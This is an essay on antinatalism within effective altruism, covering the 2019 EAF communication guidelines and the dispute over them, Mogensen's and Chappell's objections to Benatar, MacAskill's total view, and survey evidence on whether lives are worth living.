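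Tomasik regards the model as simplistic, and thinks the date of space colonisation matters much less than how much suffering it will involve, which depends partly on the colonisers' values. The children of would-be antinatalists would probably care more about suffering than average, because of their genes and upbringing. So antinatalists might reduce suffering, and even the total number of births in the long run, by having children. But Tomasik thinks that for people who are very active in reducing suffering, the time and money parenting takes would probably outweigh this benefit. Tomasik admits that the overall effect of having a child is extremely difficult to calculate.

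This uncertainty helps explain why Tomasik welcomes the antinatalist movement even though discouraging births might directly harm animals. Antinatalists take extreme suffering seriously and challenge the assumption that life is a blessing whatever horrors it contains. Spreading that concern may do good even if they are wrong about the effects of having fewer children. Tomasik would rather see them lobby for achievable goals, such as more humane slaughter of fish, and doubts that antinatalism could ever end human reproduction. Even if 99% of people accepted it, the other 1% would keep having children and pass on their genes and outlook.

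The philosopher David Pearce makes a similar objection in a reply to *Better Never to Have Been* dated 2007 and 2017. Pearce admires the personal decision not to have children, but thinks natural selection will always work against people inclined to make it. He proposes using biotechnology to replace suffering in humans and other animals with genetically programmed wellbeing, which humans can do only if they survive. His objection is to Benatar's remedy and does not show that birth is harmless. Pearce writes that coming into existence would be intrinsically good if this project succeeded, while Benatar would agree only that it was no longer a harm.

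### The 2019 communication guidelines

In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and its Foundational Research Institute, whose work on preventing astronomical suffering later continued under the name Center on Long-Term Risk, tried to change how suffering-focused writers discussed the future. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) recommended writing about practical ways to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". The advice covered all public communication, including personal blogs and scholarly publications. The guidelines advised writers who still wanted to discuss fundamental questions to include some of the best arguments against their own views, going beyond what academic norms require.

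Vollmer and colleagues give the risk of violence as a central reason for the guidelines. They were concerned about people who believe that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should maximise expected value even when almost everyone else disagrees, and that one should act on one's ideas literally. Someone who holds all three beliefs might try to cause human extinction. The foundation considered taking ideas seriously central to effective altruism and did not want to discourage it, so it chose to discourage unilateral action and reduce advocacy of the idea that the future will be bad. It also expected the guidelines to build trust with other effective altruists. It told writers to choose honesty where it conflicted with cooperation.

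Nick Beckstead, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote companion guidelines for other effective altruist organisations, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019). He asked their writers to acknowledge that the future might contain great suffering even if humanity survives. He also asked them to point out when an argument assumes that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist, since suffering-focused readers might disagree.

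In July 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded the foundation $1 million over two years, with Beckstead as one of the two grant investigators. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that suffering-focused work could be counterproductive without careful communication. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage approaches that emphasise goals shared by people with different values.

Simon Knutsson, a former researcher at the institute, argued that the guidelines suppressed pessimistic views about ethics and that the organisations involved kept the guidelines from the public (Knutsson 2019). According to Knutsson, the foundation's managers indicated that future funding was likely for those who followed the guidelines, and one of them asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of *The world destruction argument*. Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the only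 motive, because Beckstead and several endorsers of the companion guidelines had promoted views such as traditional utilitarianism, which can also recommend killing everyone. When Knutsson asked whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, Open Philanthropy replied that it had nothing to add to its grant page, and the foundation declined to answer. Knutsson did not claim to have conclusive evidence for every allegation, and did not accuse the foundation's staff of malicious intentions.

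The Effective Altruism Foundation made the guidelines public in 2019 and discussed them in a review of its work that year. It explained that people working on extinction and people working on astronomical suffering had hardly collaborated until 2018, and that it felt responsible for ensuring that readers who adopted its priorities also shared its opposition to violence. It expected the guidelines to increase interest from major funders and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. It admitted that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner.

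In the comments, a reader objected that the exchange was one-sided. The reader said suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views, while the other side only had to mention risks that it should already care about. Vollmer replied that the two sets of guidelines made similar demands, that balanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists, and that most of the feedback had been positive. The reader also asked about advocating voluntary human extinction, which Benatar hopes for. Vollmer answered that this might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing and context.

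The foundation openly connected the guidelines with funding, but that does not establish that Open Philanthropy paid for silence. Knutsson has a stronger case about the effect on debate. Beckstead mostly asked writers to add qualifications, whereas the foundation encouraged writers on its own side to leave out a conclusion that some of them believed. The clause about honesty protected people who insisted on stating that conclusion, but did little for readers who might never come across it. The foundation had promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020, but in *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that it had postponed the evaluation by a few months.

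## How effective altruists judge whether lives are worth living

Effective altruists who wonder whether it is good to create people have to decide whether a life with more good than bad in it is worth starting, and find out how many people have such lives. Benatar is pessimistic on both points, but someone could agree with him on only one. They might think that happy lives are worth starting but rare, or that most people are happy but their happiness was no reason to create them.

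### Mogensen's objection

Some philosophers grant Benatar's asymmetry but deny that his conclusion follows from it. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) considers three possibilities for a person called Csaba, whose life would have two periods.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Csaba never exists | – | – |
| A mild life | 1 | 1 |
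| A mixed life | 5 | −1 |

The mild life contains a little pleasure and no pain, so Benatar is indifferent between it and never existing. The mixed life contains some mild suffering, but the happiness of the first period seems to more than make up for it, so the mixed life seems better for Csaba than the mild one. Benatar believes that the mixed life is worse than never existing. But if the mixed life is better than the mild one, this cannot be true, because the mild life would then be worse than never existing too, and Benatar says that it is not.

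Mogensen traces the problem to the decomposition principle, which Benatar needs to get from "the pain counts against existing and the pleasure does not count in favour" to "existing is worse". This step would be simple arithmetic if the pleasure in a new life added exactly zero, since −1 plus 0 is −1. But the pleasure can't add exactly zero, because lives of (1, 1) and (5, 5) would then both be exactly as good as never existing, and therefore as good as each other.

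Philosophers who want to keep some kind of neutrality therefore say that a happy life is neither better than never existing, nor worse, nor equally good. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with the difficulty of saying whether visiting a moderately interesting museum is better than playing the computer game Civilization and losing. Winning is more fun than losing, but it isn't clearly better than the museum either. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, suspects that we are bad at estimating small differences. If he is wrong and some things cannot be ranked, adding something bad to something neutral need not make the result worse.

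To escape the objection, Benatar would have to deny that it can ever be better for someone to suffer at one time for greater happiness at another. He can hardly do that, because he thinks pleasure can outweigh pain for people who already exist. If he says that the trade is good only for existing people, and that before Csaba exists the mild life is the better prospect, then parents who could choose would have to prefer, for their child's sake, a life of faint, painless contentment to Nora's ninety happy years with one broken wrist. That is much harder to believe than the four judgements Benatar uses to support his asymmetry.

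Draper (2023) reaches a similar diagnosis in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepting all four of Benatar's claims but concluding that a happy life and never existing are incomparable, so neither is better.

Mogensen's reasoning also protects the procreation asymmetry from a common objection. Critics say that anyone who accepts it should welcome human extinction, because future generations would include some miserable people and the happy ones would count for nothing. This assumes the decomposition principle too. But rejecting the principle makes it hard to show that humanity's survival is good. Mogensen uses an example with two people, Afryea, who exists in every outcome, and Beom-seok, who may not:

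| | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | – |
| Unequal pair | 6 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 5 | 5 |

The equal pair is no better than Afryea alone, because the only difference is an extra happy person. The equal pair is better than the unequal pair, since it has a higher total and no inequality. So the unequal pair cannot be better than Afryea alone, even though Afryea gains a unit and nobody suffers. Adding Beom-seok has cancelled out a benefit to Afryea, who already exists. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it can cancel out both good and bad. New happy lives may also neutralise the benefits that some people give as reasons for humanity to survive, such as art, science or the comfort of the last generation.

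### Is it good to make happy people?

Other critics reject the asymmetry itself. In *Against Anti-natalism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell describes a playground where a child scrapes her knee, cries, and is soon playing again. Chappell thinks that anyone who would prefer an empty playground treats harm as all that matters, and he offers a parody in which only benefits matter. On that view, we would have no reason to avoid creating a child who would suffer constantly, because if the child never existed, nobody would benefit from the absence of suffering. That conclusion is absurd, and Chappell thinks it is just as wrong to dismiss the absence of happiness on the ground that nobody is deprived of it.

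The parody works against people whose only argument is that nobody is deprived. Benatar also argues that his asymmetry explains several common judgements, and the reverse asymmetry has no such support. However, Chappell has another explanation for the judgement that we have no duty to create happy people. Donating a kidney to a dialysis patient is good, but nobody has to do it, and having children may be good and optional in the same way. This explains why no woman has a duty to bear a happy child. But people who share Benatar's judgement may think we would have no duty to create a happy person even if we could do it by pressing a button, and Chappell's explanation would not account for that.

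Chappell also considers the objection that parents gamble with their children's lives without consent, and compares parents to paramedics who stitch an unconscious person's wound on the assumption that the patient will thank them later. The comparison is imperfect because the paramedics are saving someone from death, whereas a child who is never conceived is in no danger.

William MacAskill, a leading effective altruist, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that any argument against creating a life of suffering would also be a good argument for creating a flourishing one. He finds it intuitive that the existence of happy children who go on to lead lives full of love and accomplishment makes the world at least a little better, even apart from their effects on others. He favours the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it. Because he is uncertain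 which moral theory is right, he adds a low threshold of wellbeing that a new life must exceed before creating it is good. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, objects that MacAskill defends the total view in only about four pages and quickly dismisses the view that making happy people is neutral, although many philosophers think that view is roughly right.

Vinding disputes MacAskill's claim about "any argument". Benatar's asymmetry, for example, whether or not it is convincing, is an argument against creating miserable people that does not support creating happy ones. Vinding also finds the example of the children ambiguous, because they already exist and most defenders of the procreation asymmetry agree that it is good for existing children to stay happy. A fairer test would ask whether we had a reason to create them.

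Vinding's most important objection is that MacAskill does not ask whether happy lives can make up for miserable ones. If a future civilisation contained a quadrillion people and 99.9% of them had excellent lives, the remaining trillion could still suffer horribly. Someone might agree that creating happy people is good but deny that any number of them could justify this suffering, whereas the total view implies that enough happiness would.

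### What surveys say about the asymmetry

MacAskill and Vinding both cite *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 474 Americans considered either a world in which some people always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured, or a world in which everybody's life mixed the two feelings. On average, they thought that about 75% of people would have to be happy, or each person happy about 75% of the time, for the world to be better than no world at all.

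Caviola and colleagues told another 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity, because earlier participants might have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. The average requirement fell to between 60% and 62%, a ratio of roughly 1.5 to 1, and the most common answer was 51%. Vinding cites the ratios above one to one as evidence that people give suffering extra weight.

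MacAskill relies on the experiments about adding people. In one, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people with neutral lives and rated how it would change if one more person joined it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one. These ratings are about equally far from the midpoint of 4, so participants thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad.

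The wording of the question can change this result a lot. In a pilot study by the same researchers, 172 people considered pushing a button to create a new world with 10 unhappy people. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that they typically wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. In another pilot, 101 people rated creating a happy person 4.4 out of 7, barely above neutral, and creating an unhappy person 1.4.

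Participants may also have considered a new person's effects on parents and society, which a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The psychology of population ethics* says people struggle to ignore. If participants did, their approval of adding a happy person is weak evidence about the procreation asymmetry.

Even so, the surveys give little support to Benatar's view. Someone who wants three happy people for every unhappy one, or even 100, still thinks enough happiness can justify creating people who suffer. The strict procreation asymmetry is also unpopular. Caviola and colleagues describe a 2019 study by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Only 15% of participants thought the child's suffering would be relevant to the decision but their happiness would not, while nearly 75% thought both would be.

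### How good are actual lives?

If happy lives are worth starting, it matters a lot how common they are. Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* that three psychological tendencies make most people think their lives are much better than they are. People remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, and expect the future to go better than it does. They adapt to misfortune, so somebody who becomes disabled may later report being almost as satisfied as before. They also compare their lives with other people's, so they overlook hardships that everyone shares, such as tiredness, illness and the death of parents.

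Adaptation, comparison with others and optimistic bias are good reasons to be cautious about how people rate their own lives, but they don't establish that most lives are bad. A person who adapts to a disability may feel better, so their higher rating may be accurate. Comparison can also lower ratings, since some people envy their neighbours. Optimistic bias does inflate ratings, but by an unknown amount, so a life rated 8 out of 10 might really be a 7 or a 3.

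Mogensen cites international survey data from 2014 in which about 84% of respondents called themselves very or quite happy. The World Happiness Report, which asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, can look less positive. Vinding notes in *Narrative Self-Deception* that most people in the 2017 edition gave a rating of 5 or below, and that the scale has no negative numbers for people who think their lives are bad overall. Such ratings are useful for comparing people or countries, but they don't show whether a life contains more good than bad.

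*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry that Caviola and colleagues found to the World Happiness Report's life ratings, and concludes that the world's total wellbeing is negative. This assumes that the asymmetry also holds for those ratings. But Caviola and colleagues' participants gave much less extra weight to suffering when it was mild and equal in intensity to the happiness, and a low life rating doesn't necessarily mean suffering nearly as intense as torture.

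Researchers can also ask people directly whether their lives contain more suffering or happiness. According to Astral Codex Ten, MacAskill cites a survey in which 16% of Americans said more suffering, 40% said more happiness, and 44% said the two were about even. Nine per cent wished they had never been born. A survey in India gave similar results. These answers are more relevant to Benatar's claim than ratings out of 10, but they still depend on people's memories, which he distrusts.

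Experience sampling relies less on memory because it contacts people at random moments and asks what they are doing. critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn't worth living* (2022) quotes MacAskill's account of an unpublished study of 8,500 people. Participants said whether they would skip to the end of their current activity if they could have its results without the experience. Someone making tea, for example, could skip straight to drinking it. On average, participants chose to skip about 40% of their waking hours.

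The 40% figure measures how much time people would skip, without weighing how good or bad that time is. Suppose a woman is awake for 16 hours and spends 6.4 of them on chores worth −1 an hour and the other 9.6 on things worth +3 an hour. She would skip 40% of her day, but its total value is still +22.4. This may be why the researchers estimated from people's answers that only about 12% would skip their whole lives. People may also skip a dull journey because they are impatient for dinner, without thinking that the journey is worse than experiencing nothing.

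The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2016) got bleaker results with a different question. *Suffering* describes pilot studies in which advanced philosophy students in Mainz received ten text messages a day for a week, at random times. Each time, they decided whether they would take the moment just before the message into an eternal afterlife made up only of moments they had chosen. They rejected 69% of the moments. When Metzinger dropped the afterlife and asked whether they would like to relive the moment in this life, they rejected just under 72%.

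Metzinger acknowledges that the students were not a representative sample. They accepted an average of 11.8 moments a week, which Metzinger gives as almost 31% of the samples. This implies that they rated only about 38 of the 70 messages, and they may have missed messages more often when they were absorbed in something enjoyable or too upset to look at a phone. The question is also demanding, because many people would not want to relive an ordinary breakfast or a joke that depends on surprise, but that does not make either experience bad.

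The students' reactions give Benatar some support. The low scores surprised all of them, and many tried to explain the scores away, for example by saying that most moments are neutral or that only the best experiences matter. Metzinger suggests that evolution may have made us tell optimistic stories about our lives to keep us going. But the students who called most of their moments neutral may have been right, because the study did not let them distinguish a neutral moment from a bad one.

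Averages can also hide extreme suffering. OPIS, an organisation that works on preventing intense suffering, points out in *How to quantify global human suffering?* that measures of life satisfaction do not measure suffering directly. It asked 485 people how long and how badly they had suffered from various conditions over a year. It thinks they almost certainly overestimated many of the durations, but that their answers captured extreme suffering that momentary ratings may miss. This matters most to people who think that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, since a high average may do little to reassure them.

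### The argument from suicide rates

Some effective altruists argue that most lives must be worth living, because few people die by suicide and far more would if most lives were bad.

Tomasik replies on Reducing Suffering that suicide is frightening and often painful, so the chance to end a terrible life does not justify imposing one. Tomasik also doubts that only a tiny minority would prefer never to have existed. Major depression affects about 6.7% of American adults each year, and some of them probably wish they had not been born. In the survey that MacAskill cites, 9% of Americans wished they had never been born, which supports Tomasik's doubt and far exceeds the share who die by suicide.

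People whose lives are going badly may also stay alive because they fear death, want to spare their families, or hope that things will improve. Metzinger thinks evolution has given us an "existence bias" that makes us do almost anything to survive. On Benatar's view, a low suicide rate could show at most that lives are worth continuing, not that they were worth starting. The argument from low suicide rates does count against the claim that most people find their lives unbearable, but Benatar's antinatalism does not depend on that claim.

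### Why the neutral point matters

To judge from life ratings whether a life is worth living, we need to know the neutral point, the level of wellbeing above which a life is good for the person living it. A life rated 4 out of 10 counts as +2 for each year if the neutral point is 2, but as −1 if it is 5.

MacAskill found only two small studies that asked people where the neutral point lies. Respondents in Ghana and Kenya put it at 0.6, and those in a British study put it between 1 and 2. According to Astral Codex Ten, combining answers about the neutral point with life ratings suggests that about 5–10% of people have lives below it. But the ratings and the neutral points came from different people, who may have used the scale differently.

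Donors who agree about what two charities achieve can still disagree about which does more good, because they put the neutral point in different places. Suppose a donor can either save someone who would live another 50 years, rating their life 4 out of 10, or raise 80 people's ratings by one point for a year. Raising the ratings adds 80 points wherever the neutral point lies. Saving the life adds 100 points if the neutral point is 2, adds 50 if it is 3, and subtracts 50 if it is 5, so it does more good than raising the ratings only in the first case.

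A negative total would not mean that we should let the person die. The calculation leaves out the grief of friends and relatives, and the person's own wish to live. It also uses the same neutral point for saving lives and creating them, which Benatar would reject. Someone who accepts his distinction between starting a life and continuing one could spend a great deal to save a person, even if they would have advised against creating that person.

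In the comments on *Against Anti-natalism*, one reader suggested a compromise for people unsure whether most lives are good. Humanity would keep its population at the minimum needed to avoid extinction and make progress in philosophy, and decide later whether to grow. Another reader replied that a large population leaves future generations just as free to choose, while aiming for the minimum risks falling below it. The first reader answered that settling space would be harder to reverse, because some colonies might keep multiplying even if antinatalism turned out to be right, and that creating people with bad lives might itself be an irreparable mistake.
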